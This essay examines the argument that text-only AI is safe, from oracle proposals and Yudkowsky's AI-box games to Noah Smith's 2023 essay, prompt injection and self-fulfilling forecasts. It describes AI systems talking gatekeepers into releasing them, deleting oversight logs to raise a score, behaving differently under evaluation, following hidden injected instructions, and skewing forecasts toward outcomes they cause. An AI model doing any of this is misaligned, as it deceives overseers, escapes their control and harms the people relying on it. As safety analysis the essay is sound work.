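# The argument that text-only AI is safe: its history and where it fails

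## What the argument says and how text reaches the world

According to the argument that text-only AI is safe, an AI that only writes cannot do serious harm, because words on a screen do nothing until somebody acts on them, and that person is free not to. By contrast, a fault in an AI that drives cars, trades shares or steers factory machines can hurt people directly. People have made this argument since the early 2000s, at first about imagined machines of superhuman intelligence that would answer questions from inside a sealed computer, and since late 2022 about ChatGPT and later chatbots. "All they do is talk," the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023).

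Call a system text-only if its only output is text shown to a person, with no program acting on that text automatically. The argument about such systems needs three premises, though the people who make it seldom list them:

1. **Channel premise:** the system's output reaches the world only as text that a person reads.
2. **Reader premise:** the person who reads the text can and will refuse to act on harmful text.
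3. **Persistence premise:** a text-only system will stay text-only once it is useful.
4. **Conclusion:** a text-only system cannot cause serious harm, now or later.

The first two premises support the claim that text-only AI is safe today, and the third that it will stay safe. The reader premise also relies on an unstated assumption that reading does no serious damage by itself, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

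*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) states the channel premise in nearly pure form, that a question-answering system can influence the world only through its user. This is true by definition for a text-only system, but it is an open question whether the products people call chatbots fit the definition. Any case in which a program carries out a model's text before a person has read it is evidence against the premise. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues conceded early on that the line between text-only systems and systems that act physically is fuzzy, since anyone could connect a text system's output to motors and switches.

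Evidence on the reader premise comes from experiments that measure whether people change their beliefs or conduct after reading a model's text, and from records of people who came to harm after acting on such text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists suicides in which language models were involved, and notes that models sometimes supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Involvement does not establish causation, and the models' contribution has to be judged case by case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. This bias matters to the reader premise because people cannot refuse a harmful text if they do not notice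 that it is harmful.

The persistence premise is a prediction about companies and customers, so we can test it against product history. An early test came on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI's post *ChatGPT plugins* announced add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use the services of firms such as Expedia and Instacart.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that text-only AI is safe may mean any of three things. The strong version, which is the conclusion above, is that a text-only system cannot cause serious harm. The comparative version is that a text-only system is safer than the same system would be if it could act directly. The marginal version is that a text-only system adds little to the danger that books, search engines and persuasive people already pose.

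A single good counterexample refutes the strong version, provided both sides agree on what "serious" means, which they often don't. One suicide caused by text refutes the broad claim that text cannot do serious harm, but even a hundred would not refute Smith's claim that language models could not end humanity.

Such counterexamples do little to weaken the other two versions. Suppose a text-only assistant wrongly persuades an office worker to wipe a client's archive, and the client goes bankrupt. The strong version is then false. But the same assistant with its own access to the archive could have wiped it without persuading anyone, so the comparative version still holds. Amodei, Olah and colleagues took roughly this position in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that systems which only output recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas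 machines in control of industrial processes can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Kenton and colleagues wrote their paper partly to challenge the idea that text systems can do little serious harm, but they could consistently call those systems "arguably safer" than ones that take physical actions.

If a chatbot gives a poisoner a recipe that works, the strong version of the argument again fails. The marginal version can still hold if the same recipe is in a handbook at the public library, because the chatbot may then have saved the poisoner only a few hours. Smith argued this way about weapons of mass destruction, claiming that whatever a model can teach came from the web, books or papers, where a determined search would have found it anyway.

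Refuting the marginal version takes different evidence from refuting the comparative version. The obvious way to challenge the marginal version is with what the Singapore Consensus calls an uplift study, which measures how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. The comparative version is harder to refute directly because it holds everything fixed except the ability to act. But other things may change in practice. If people believe that text is harmless, they may give a text-only system to far more people, with far less checking, than they would a system that can act directly.

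### What a language model does

Nearly all the systems now in dispute rest on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers, that its developers have trained to continue text. It handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", it might assign 0.4 to "mat", 0.15 to "floor" and tiny amounts to thousands of others (the numbers are only illustrative). A small program around the network picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

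P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training follows the same pattern. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, developers collect an enormous amount of text from the web, separate the last word of each sentence from the words before it, and adjust the network until it predicts that last word well from the rest. Further training rewards the answers people prefer. This changes which continuations are likely, sometimes greatly, but the network still produces only probabilities over tokens.

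A model's output has no effect on the world until a person or another program uses it. OpenAI wrote in its plugins post that a language model can only emit text out of the box, and that this text may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process".

That other process is part of the system rather than the model, and popular versions of the argument tend to blur the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. A language model almost always produces only text, but the system may do more, depending on what its builders attached.

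### Text, interpreter, effect

Every route from words to consequences has three parts: a text, something that interprets it, and an effect. The interpreter may be a person, a crowd, a market or a program.

Take the sentence "delete the old files", and suppose that a model has produced it.

A sentence telling the reader to delete old files is advice when it is shown to someone reading about computer maintenance at home. That person may have no old files or may want to keep them. Files are lost only if the person decides which ones count as old and deletes them, and the loss is limited to their own computer.

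The same four words become an instruction when they reach an employee in a message that seems to come from the IT department. The employee has a password to the company's shared drive and usually does what IT asks. A careful employee will phone first, but a busy one may not, and then two hundred colleagues would lose their files. The interpreter is still a human being who can refuse, but now has more power over files and more reason to comply.

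The English sentence does nothing when passed to a command line. The program that reads commands looks for another program called "delete", usually fails to find it and prints an error. The request has to be written in the command language, for instance `find /archive -type f -mtime +365 -delete`, which removes every file in the archive that nobody has modified for more than a year. A language model can write that line as easily as the English one. The program then carries it out in a second or two, without checking whether anyone still needs the files. If the builders want a person to approve the command first, they have to add that step.

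The size of a text's effect depends far more on the interpreter than on the text itself. In discussing how to measure an AI's influence, Amodei and colleagues imagined a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The choice to press it or not is only one bit of information. A one-word answer can have as large an effect if it triggers a similar switch.

Text can also affect the world through markets and crowds, which are less familiar interpreters than individual readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described a system that predicts a certain share will rise, which leads investors to bid up the price. Each investor was free to ignore the prediction, but none could have stopped the price from moving. This fits poorly with a premise about readers that assumes a single sensible person. Individuals can also carry out what an AI cannot do itself. In *AI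 risk as a global environmental problem*, Häggström (2023) answered the objection that an AI must reach the physical world to be dangerous by noting that an AI without robots has an excellent alternative in humans. His reply shows that this route exists, but measurement is needed to establish how often people can be talked into things.

### Oracles, agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An oracle is an AI designed to answer questions and to affect the world in no other way. The standard treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). The idea is still current, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses a prominent example, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which is meant to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, points out that even a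 perfect oracle interacts with the world by taking in questions and giving answers. Most chatbots are not oracles in the strict sense, because they also write poems, play characters and keep people company.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, and is usually a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. (The "language agents" of Kenton and colleagues are something else: their term covers systems whose only action is to write, so it is close to "text-only system" here.)

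An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes text in a fixed format, and a surrounding program reads it and carries it out as a command. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models; other code performs the operation and returns the result to the model as more text. An agent that deletes an archive has, in a narrow sense, only produced text, but the channel premise fails for it because no human had to read that text before the program carried it out.

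In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, someone might put "delete the old files" in white text on a web page's white background. An agent visiting the page to summarise it then treats the line as an instruction and issues a tool call to delete the files, although its user never saw the line.

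### Who, if anyone, means the harm

The same words can also do damage for quite different reasons, and the premises hold up differently in each case.

Text may also cause harm because the system's maker failed to foresee something. For example, a model trained on thousands of forum posts about full hard disks might recommend deleting old files to a user whose old files are the only copy of a dissertation. Amodei and colleagues call this an accident, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. The user wants no harm and would reject the advice if they could see the danger. Kenton and colleagues list separately cases where the output is sound but the user misunderstands it.

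A user may also intend the harm. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a convincing message that appears to come from the IT department, then send it to the staff. The fraudster is the first to read the text and wants to act on it. The reader premise therefore depends on the victims, who do not know that a machine wrote the message.

Early writers on oracles worried about a system that might seek harm in pursuit of its own aims. Suppose the old files are the logs engineers use to check the system's answers, and its score goes up when the logs are missing. The system can have "aims" in this sense without wishes or malice, as long as training favoured whatever raises the score and some texts raise it through what readers do next. Accordingly, Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not refer to intent. It requires that a person responds in a way that benefits the system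 because the text bypassed the person's reasoning, induced a faulty state of mind or applied pressure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke expressed this worry in a simple model. An oracle can give any of the answers o₁, …, oₙ, or an answer e that leads its operators to release it. If release brings the highest reward, an oracle that maximises reward and is capable enough will choose e. Restricting the oracle to text doesn't prevent this, because e is itself text. The model assumes that such an answer exists and that the oracle can find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose these assumptions because they are pessimistic, and did not base them on findings about any real machine.

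How close current AI systems are to escaping human control is disputed and changing quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they lacked the capabilities to do so, though they were improving in relevant areas. By July the Singapore Consensus described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One of its examples is evaluation awareness, in which some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model can do this in a plain chat window.

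## Who has argued that text-only systems are safe

The idea of locking up a powerful AI and using only its answers is older than the argument about text. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler later argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, and examine and use their results safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported both ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He rejected Drexler's.

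Drexler, at least in Vinge's account, made a weaker claim than the strong version of the argument. He held that safety comes from people examining the results, whether essays or engine designs. Those people must be able to recognise a harmful result and be free to refuse it, which is a stricter requirement than in many later versions of the argument.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. If you were that prisoner, a year of your time would be about 32 seconds of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The prisoner has enough time, but also needs to know something about the masters to give advice that works on them. Vinge himself doubted that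 speed amounts to insight, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human understanding.

He had a different objection to rules built into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and that competition between people would then favour the unrestricted one. This objection applies even if the machine cannot outwit the people confining it. It is an objection to the persistence premise, and he made it almost thirty years before ChatGPT.

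### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, published a web page that opens with an argument between two people. The first wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second answers that an AI of more than human ability would talk them into letting it out. The first replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no," which applies the reader premise, without qualification, to a machine smarter than any person.

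Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter by role-play. He would play the AI, and someone who believed a box could contain it would play a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They would talk for at least two hours in a private chat channel, and if the AI was still inside at the end, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper a small sum. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. The second game lasted about four hours, according to a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list. Both men let him out, as an exchange between Yudkowsky and a list member confirms. He lost two of three later games, according to the wiki entry *AI-box experiment*.

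After the second game he wrote down a protocol, in which several rules handicap the AI and others handicap the gatekeeper. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper real money, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to free the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape has therefore not lost. The gatekeeper, in turn, must keep talking until the time is up and decide without consulting friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the other player can announce that the week has passed, whereas a real laboratory could give its staff that week.

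If the gatekeepers played in earnest, two defeats are enough to refute the claim that a committed person can always say no, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often people would give in. Yudkowsky played the AI every time, and his stated policy was to play only against people who advocated keeping an AI in a box and could not imagine how it would persuade them. Because the players keep the conversations secret, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to something a real AI could use or to something that works only in a game. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected anyone who read the transcript to say that it wouldn't have worked on them. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

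He also suggested harder variants, including one in which a majority of a committee of gatekeepers would have to agree to the release. That would have been a closer test of how an organisation makes decisions. The speaker in his dialogue claims only that one resolute person can refuse. Even if that is wrong, a defender of text-only AI could still argue that a group with sensible procedures can refuse.

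### Oracles from 2008 to 2014

By 2008 the proposal was known as "Oracle AI". That year, Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* described what happens every time somebody "reinvents" it. Yudkowsky opposed the idea, and its proposers appear only in his retelling, but his account is useful because it separates several reasons for thinking oracles safe that people tend to treat as one.

One reason people gave for thinking text-only systems safe was that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it needs a goal to decide how to think, because good answers are rare among all possible strings of text and something has to steer the machine towards them. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. When someone asks you the time and you say half past seven, you don't notice wanting anything, yet your answer depended on a brain that could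 understand the question and a watch you had bought to tell the time.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a good oracle has to search hard for its answers, but not that the search will extend to acting on the outside world. A chess program also searches hard, and it only chooses moves. Yudkowsky reached the second claim by supposing that a superintelligent oracle would acquire subgoals, such as gathering information and improving its own code. How far a given system does either depends on how people build it.

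When he objected that powerful machines have side effects, his proposers moved to the box, with talk as the only way out. He answered with the role-play experiments: "human beings are not secure systems." They then suggested giving the AI itself the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any breach. Utility here is the score by which the AI ranks outcomes. Suppose an action has a probability p of some forbidden effect and is otherwise worth u. Its expected utility is

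(1 − p) × u + p × (−∞) = −∞, for any p above zero.

For a physical computer, p is never zero, because the moving mass in its hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything nearby. Every option therefore scores minus infinity, and the AI has no basis for choosing among them. Yudkowsky admitted that the proposal was silly but said he had heard people make it. A finite penalty avoids the infinite scores, but someone then has to specify which effects count, which was the difficulty he wanted readers to see.

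He also worried about an oracle that works. If it does not consider what will happen after people act on its answers, or does not care about the same things they do, people end up directing powers they could not have invented. A reader commented below the post that somebody might ask how to take over the world and receive an answer that would work. This example is consistent with the channel premise, since the answer is only text on a screen, but it contradicts the reader premise, because the person reading the answer has no wish to refuse.

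Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of the strong version, still left the comparative version open. He did not say that an oracle was impossible to build, and he wrote in the comments that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety one would provide, partly because the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the idea might be important.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the comparative version its fullest treatment in 2012, in *Thinking inside the box*. They assumed an AI of at least human intelligence that sits on a single physical machine, has a read-only store of background knowledge and can be returned to an earlier state. Kenton and colleagues summarise the verdict: oracles may be safer than unrestricted AI, but they remain dangerous. The 2012 paper recommends physical controls together with research into the oracle's motivation. (A debate the same year about "tool AI",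 software that computes answers without pursuing goals, covered neighbouring ground.)

The weak point in this account is the people around the machine. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, wrote that oracles "are not particularly safe", because humans are vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the oracle. Dependence is a difficult case for the reader premise because, after some years, the operators may no longer know how to manage without the oracle, even though nobody deceives them and they could ignore its answer on any given day.

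Armstrong also called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". This is easy to defend for the worst case. A general AI can also answer questions, so it can cause every outcome an oracle can, as well as others, and its worst outcome is therefore at least as bad. But this holds only if everything else is equal. It does not show which machine will do more damage in practice, because that also depends on how many copies people run and who has access to them.

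In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was more doubtful about the ranking. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes two of his alternatives to the oracle. A "genie" carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims in the world by itself. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and if you mean to contain one tightly, you might as well ask it for blueprints instead of letting it act. But whoever controls an oracle may misuse it, and an arrangement that depends on one person takes on that person's faults. People who could build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI, which again puts the persistence premise in doubt.

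The reading group's notes add an objection to the idea that people can inspect a plan before approving it. If a machine misunderstands what you value, its description of the future its plan would produce may mislead you. The description can't cover everything, so the machine has to choose what to mention, and it will point out the feature that would horrify you only if it already suspects that you would mind. Otherwise the description may seem fine, and you would have no reason to reject the plan. Checking also takes time, and the notes suggest that supervised machines might lose out to unsupervised ones even where the supervision is worth having, which is close to what Vinge had predicted.

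### From recommendations to language agents

In 2016 the claim appeared as an aside in mainstream machine-learning research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed growing autonomy among the trends that would make accidents matter more in future. In that passage, it said that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm".

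This is the comparative version, hedged with "typically" and "relatively", and the paper does not argue for it at length. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might put a wet mop into an electrical socket, so it makes sense to distinguish recommending from acting. If the trouble with machines that act is that people cannot always correct them, this implies that people can correct a recommendation, which is the reader premise again. That was reasonable enough for speech software in 2016, because a user whose sentence was misheard would see the wrong words and retype them.

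Five years later, Kenton and his co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, observed that safety researchers had mostly studied machines that act and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only write. They tentatively attributed this to the belief they meant to challenge, that such systems can do little serious harm, and cited the 2016 paper for it. Their paraphrase is a little stronger than the original, which called the potential for harm only relatively limited.

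The challenge from Kenton and colleagues differs from earlier ones because it does not require a superhuman mind. They built on the 2012 oracle paper but dropped its assumption of human or greater intelligence, and they did not limit their systems to answering questions. They could therefore discuss existing models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The danger they describe begins with a designer's mistake, such as training on the wrong data or rewarding the wrong thing, and can end in harmful, deceptive or manipulative text even if the system never plans an escape. The paper mainly catalogs possible failures, some of them in hypothetical systems, and leaves open how large the harm would be.

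They still held that text-only systems are safer than systems that can act physically. They wrote that a system limited to text is less able to take control of its surroundings and so avoids some physical harms, although a sufficiently intelligent one might manipulate its gatekeepers into giving it access to machinery. Because a restricted system looks easier to control, they concluded that researchers should work on aligning language agents first. They also hoped that such systems would be easier to understand, since they can explain themselves in ordinary language, but warned that these explanations are useful only if the system is rewarded for making them true.

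### Noah Smith's essay

Smith's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* brought the argument to a general audience in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Smith listed ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide, killer robots and environmental catastrophe, and found no plausible mechanism by which a language model could cause any of them. His conclusion covers only extinction. He was replying in particular to a scenario, partly Yudkowsky's, in which AIs steal money from a bank, get a laboratory to make a bacterium and pay somebody to release it.

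The essay is useful for testing the argument because Smith explained why each route was closed, and most of his reasons are checkable claims about models or people.

Smith wrote that language models only talk, and only when a person tells them to. Humans act spontaneously, he argued, because sights, sounds and their own thoughts reach them all the time, whereas a model receives one narrow kind of input at moments that people choose. People could leave a model running, at some expense, but it wasn't clear to him what it would do except produce more text. A single working tool-using agent refutes this as a claim about language models in general, because it keeps going without a fresh request and does more than write. Smith allowed that engineers might change matters, so it is fairer to say that he described the chatbots of early 2023 correctly but mistook one of their features for a lasting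 obstacle.

His point about the bank has a similar weakness, because he included an exception. He said models cannot use a banking system or change their internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Builders had strong commercial reasons to give models abilities of that kind, as OpenAI's plugins of the same year show. A payment system is more sensitive to connect, but a model lacks access to one because somebody decided not to connect it, and a safety argument that rests on such decisions needs the persistence premise.

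Smith asked what it would mean for a chatbot to control weapons, and whether the officer with the launch codes would type a question to Bing, Microsoft's search engine and chatbot, and do as it said. He thought that would be a remarkably stupid way to run a nuclear arsenal, and that people capable of it would probably find a simpler way to start a war. Any AI that did control such weapons, he thought, would have inputs and outputs other than text. He also argued that an LLM can "tell" a human to do things, but "there's really no way it can 'tell' a robot to do things" unless someone built the robot in a very silly way.

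The nuclear part of this is a reasonable judgement about institutions. The robot part is mistaken in principle, because a program can translate a line of text into motor commands just as a command line can execute one that deletes files, a possibility that Kenton and his co-authors had noted two years earlier. Whether doing so is silly depends on how well the robot works, which engineers can test.

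Smith relied on the marginal version of the argument for weapons of mass destruction, saying that a model teaching people to make them only repeats what a determined search would find. He conceded that a model might get terrorists to that information twice as fast, but doubted that this would matter to humanity's survival. He hoped that terrorists would try it, because chatbots make things up and the results might blow up in their faces. His case rests on two testable assumptions. The first is that a model produces nothing new, which is false of any model that can do original research. The second is that finding a method is most of the work. If would-be attackers mostly fail because they can't follow the method or correct their own mistakes, a model that patiently tutors them gives them help that a search engine does not.

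Smith was most careful about persuasion. He granted that a model might "technically" talk people into destroying themselves, although he thought it would need an autonomy that models then lacked. But he argued that people are already exposed to cults, drugs, charismatic despots, online trolls and depression. If the safeguards on our worst weapons can't withstand those, somebody will eventually defeat them with or without AI, so the remedy is better safeguards. That is good advice, but to show that AI adds little danger, Smith would need to compare the rates at which models and these existing influences lead people to destructive acts. A despot has to gather followers over years, while a single model can hold separate private conversations with a great many people at once. Even a slight average effect may be large in total, though Smith is right if there is no effect. Experiments are needed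 to test whether there is one.

He also argued that a rogue model could talk people into destroying humanity only if that were among the first bad things it talked them into. If it had started with something smaller, such as persuading people to bet their savings on one company's shares, organisations would have heard about it and been on their guard. This argument assumes that small failures come before large ones, that somebody notices them and that the people in charge then change what they do. The record of harm from chatbots contains plenty of small failures, so it provides some evidence about all three assumptions.

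These claims rested on a broader claim that language models are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do everything a human can, and may not bring it any closer. Smith compared a fluent chatbot to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve, which makes people assume there is an arm. But he also wrote that AGI might kill us, and so might "some sort of autonomous multi-functional AI" that fell short of it. An agent that writes and runs code, browses the web and sends email for hours at a stretch could fit that second description. By Smith's own reasoning, then, his reassurance covers the language model by itself and gives little comfort about what companies have since built around it.

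### Replies, and where the argument stands in 2026

Two readers replied below Smith's essay, and neither disputed his conclusion about the models of the time. One said that practically nobody in AI safety held the position he was answering, and that language models mattered as a milestone on the way to more powerful systems and perhaps as a spur to investment. The other said that the models had alarmed people by showing how fast the field was moving, how competition pushed large companies into risky decisions, and how hard it was to control what an artificial agent does. Smith had acknowledged that Yudkowsky would not call the existing products the superintelligences he feared. Despite the tone of the argument, the two sides disagreed mainly about what would come next.

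Olle Häggström replied the same year that an AI without robots can use humans instead. This directly answers Smith's point about robots, but it is less effective against his point about persuasion. Smith had already considered a person who releases a pathogen for money, and had said that if such people exist, some zealot will eventually pay them. To answer that, a critic has to show that a model would find and recruit such people more often, or more cheaply, than zealots do.

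Researchers still propose oracles in 2026, but in a more demanding form. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues intend their "Scientist AI" to have no goals of its own, so its safety would depend on how the system works inside as well as on the narrowness of its output. The design relies on a powerful question-answering system being possible without goals, which the people proposing oracles to Yudkowsky in 2008 took for granted and he told them they could not have.

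## Predictions that make themselves true

An AI's honest answer can affect events even if the AI has no goals and doesn't try to persuade anyone. Suppose a newspaper asks a well-regarded AI how likely a certain bank is to fail this month, and prints the answer. If enough depositors read it and withdraw their money, the forecast will have helped cause the failure it predicted, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

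This is a difficult case for the reader premise because the damage comes from many people each acting sensibly on a text that contains no lie. A depositor who reads that the bank will probably fail has good reason to withdraw their savings, since the forecast may well be right and they may lose the money if they leave it there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about shares. Shareholders would all prefer the price to rise, but any one of them who hears that it will fall is still better off selling.

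### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in this sense and gives the example of a lender that estimates a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers to another road, leaving the first one clear.

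The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem ruled out reliable economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for the disturbance, a debate that *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey subtitled *Past and Future*, recounts. Let p be the probability that the forecaster announces, and f(p) the true probability once people have heard the announcement. The forecaster needs an answer for which

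f(p) = p.

Such an answer is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. A yes-or-no question has at least one self-consistent answer whenever f is continuous. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line y = p somewhere.

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the prediction, there may be no prediction that makes itself true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19 in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%, people take precautions and the outbreak does not happen. If it is 50% or below, they do nothing and the outbreak happens.

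The opposite case, where several answers are self-consistent and something has to select one, is more troubling for an oracle.

### A bank run in numbers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper's AI and a bank that has three self-consistent forecasts. A slightly more symmetrical curve makes the arithmetic easier:

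f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

The bank fails 5% of the time if the newspaper announces a 0% risk of failure, and 95% of the time if it announces 100%. Between these, the real risk follows an S-shaped curve. Announcing a small risk changes the real risk little, but around the middle each extra percentage point of announced risk adds more than a point of real risk. The real risk f(p) equals the announced risk p at about 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941, so the newspaper's forecast will be correct if it prints any of these three numbers.

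Now suppose the developers score the system by log loss, the same penalty they use to train language models. The loss is −ln p if the bank fails and −ln(1 − p) if it survives, so a confident forecast costs little when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. The expected loss is

L(p) = −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

When a forecast cannot affect the outcome, a forecaster minimises this loss by giving the true probability. (Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.) That no longer holds when people react to the forecast:

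| Announced risk of failure | True risk after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 5.3% | 0.212 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.224 |
| 30% | 24.4% | 0.564 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 75.6% | 0.564 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.224 |
| 96.6% | 94.7% | 0.212 |

Of the three self-consistent answers, 50% scores worst, because a bank that is equally likely to fail or survive is hard to predict. A system that minimises its loss will therefore avoid it. The other two answers, 6% and 94%, have the same expected loss, since the score measures only accuracy and not whether the bank survives. A quirk of the system's training may break the tie, and so determine which of the two becomes the bank's actual chance of failing.

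If the system may announce any number, it can score slightly better by exaggerating. Announcing 3.4% scores better than the honest 5.9%, even though the true risk is then 5.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, they also found scores that bring the best answer as close to self-consistency as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But such a score still favours either the highest or the lowest of the self-consistent answers, so an honest forecast can still do harm when it chooses between a failed bank and a sound one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that a forecaster can always compute well-calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, but that they are not always desirable.

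The curve is invented. Several self-consistent answers can exist only if, somewhere along the curve, raising the announced risk by one point raises the true risk by at least one point. One customer's private chat about a bank will not have that large an effect, but a forecast in a national newspaper might. So might a chatbot that gives the same answer to a million people who each think they are asking privately.

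### The incentive as a diagram

Builders can look for this incentive before they train anything. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw a system and its surroundings as a graph in which arrows stand for causes. One node is the decision the system makes, and another is the reward it receives. For a question-answering system, the important part is short:

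answer → world state → reward

People read the answer, which affects the state of the world. The reward then depends on that state, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches what happened. (The question and the answer also have arrows of their own to the reward.)

Everitt and colleagues proved that, after removing any arrows that carry useless information to the decision, such a graph allows an incentive to control a node if and only if a path of arrows runs from that node to the reward. The world state has such a path, so some changes to the world may raise the system's score. An arrow also runs from the system's answer to the world state, so the system can change the world through its answer. Their example is a respected system whose forecast of a company's bankruptcy scares off the investors who were keeping the company afloat.

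The graph shows that a system could gain from influencing outcomes, but the size of the gain depends on the numbers, and it is zero if nobody acts on its predictions. The graph also doesn't show whether a particular training method will produce a system that exploits this opportunity.

### Seeking and landing

A system seeks a self-fulfilling answer if it works out what each possible answer would lead to and gives the one with the best expected score. It reaches such an answer without seeking it if its developers keep correcting its forecasts against actual outcomes until the two agree.

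The bank example shows how retraining settles on a forecast. Suppose the system first announces a 40% risk that the bank will fail. The true risk is then about 37%, so the developers retrain the system on the observed failures and it announces 37% the next time. That lowers the true risk to 32%, and further rounds give 27%, 21% and eventually 5.9%. If the first announcement is 60%, the same procedure raises the forecast to 94.1%. The first forecast determines the result, and no step compares a world where the bank fails with one where it stays sound.

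Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes that its own forecasts bring about leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the loss function is well behaved and people's reactions do not change too sharply with the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. Farina and Perdomo later removed the condition on people's reactions. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they showed that many natural methods of continual learning reach a randomised form of stability, in which the forecaster picks at random among the successive models.

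The training methods that lead to landing all treat the outcome as fixed. Each update moves the system towards the forecast that would have been closer to what happened. To produce seeking, a method has to credit an answer with its effects. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, can do this if the system's answers are public. Suppose the system sometimes puts the bank's risk of failure at 97%, and this makes depositors panic and the bank fail. The forecast earns an excellent score, and training makes similar forecasts more likely, because the method does not distinguish foresight from a panic the forecast caused.

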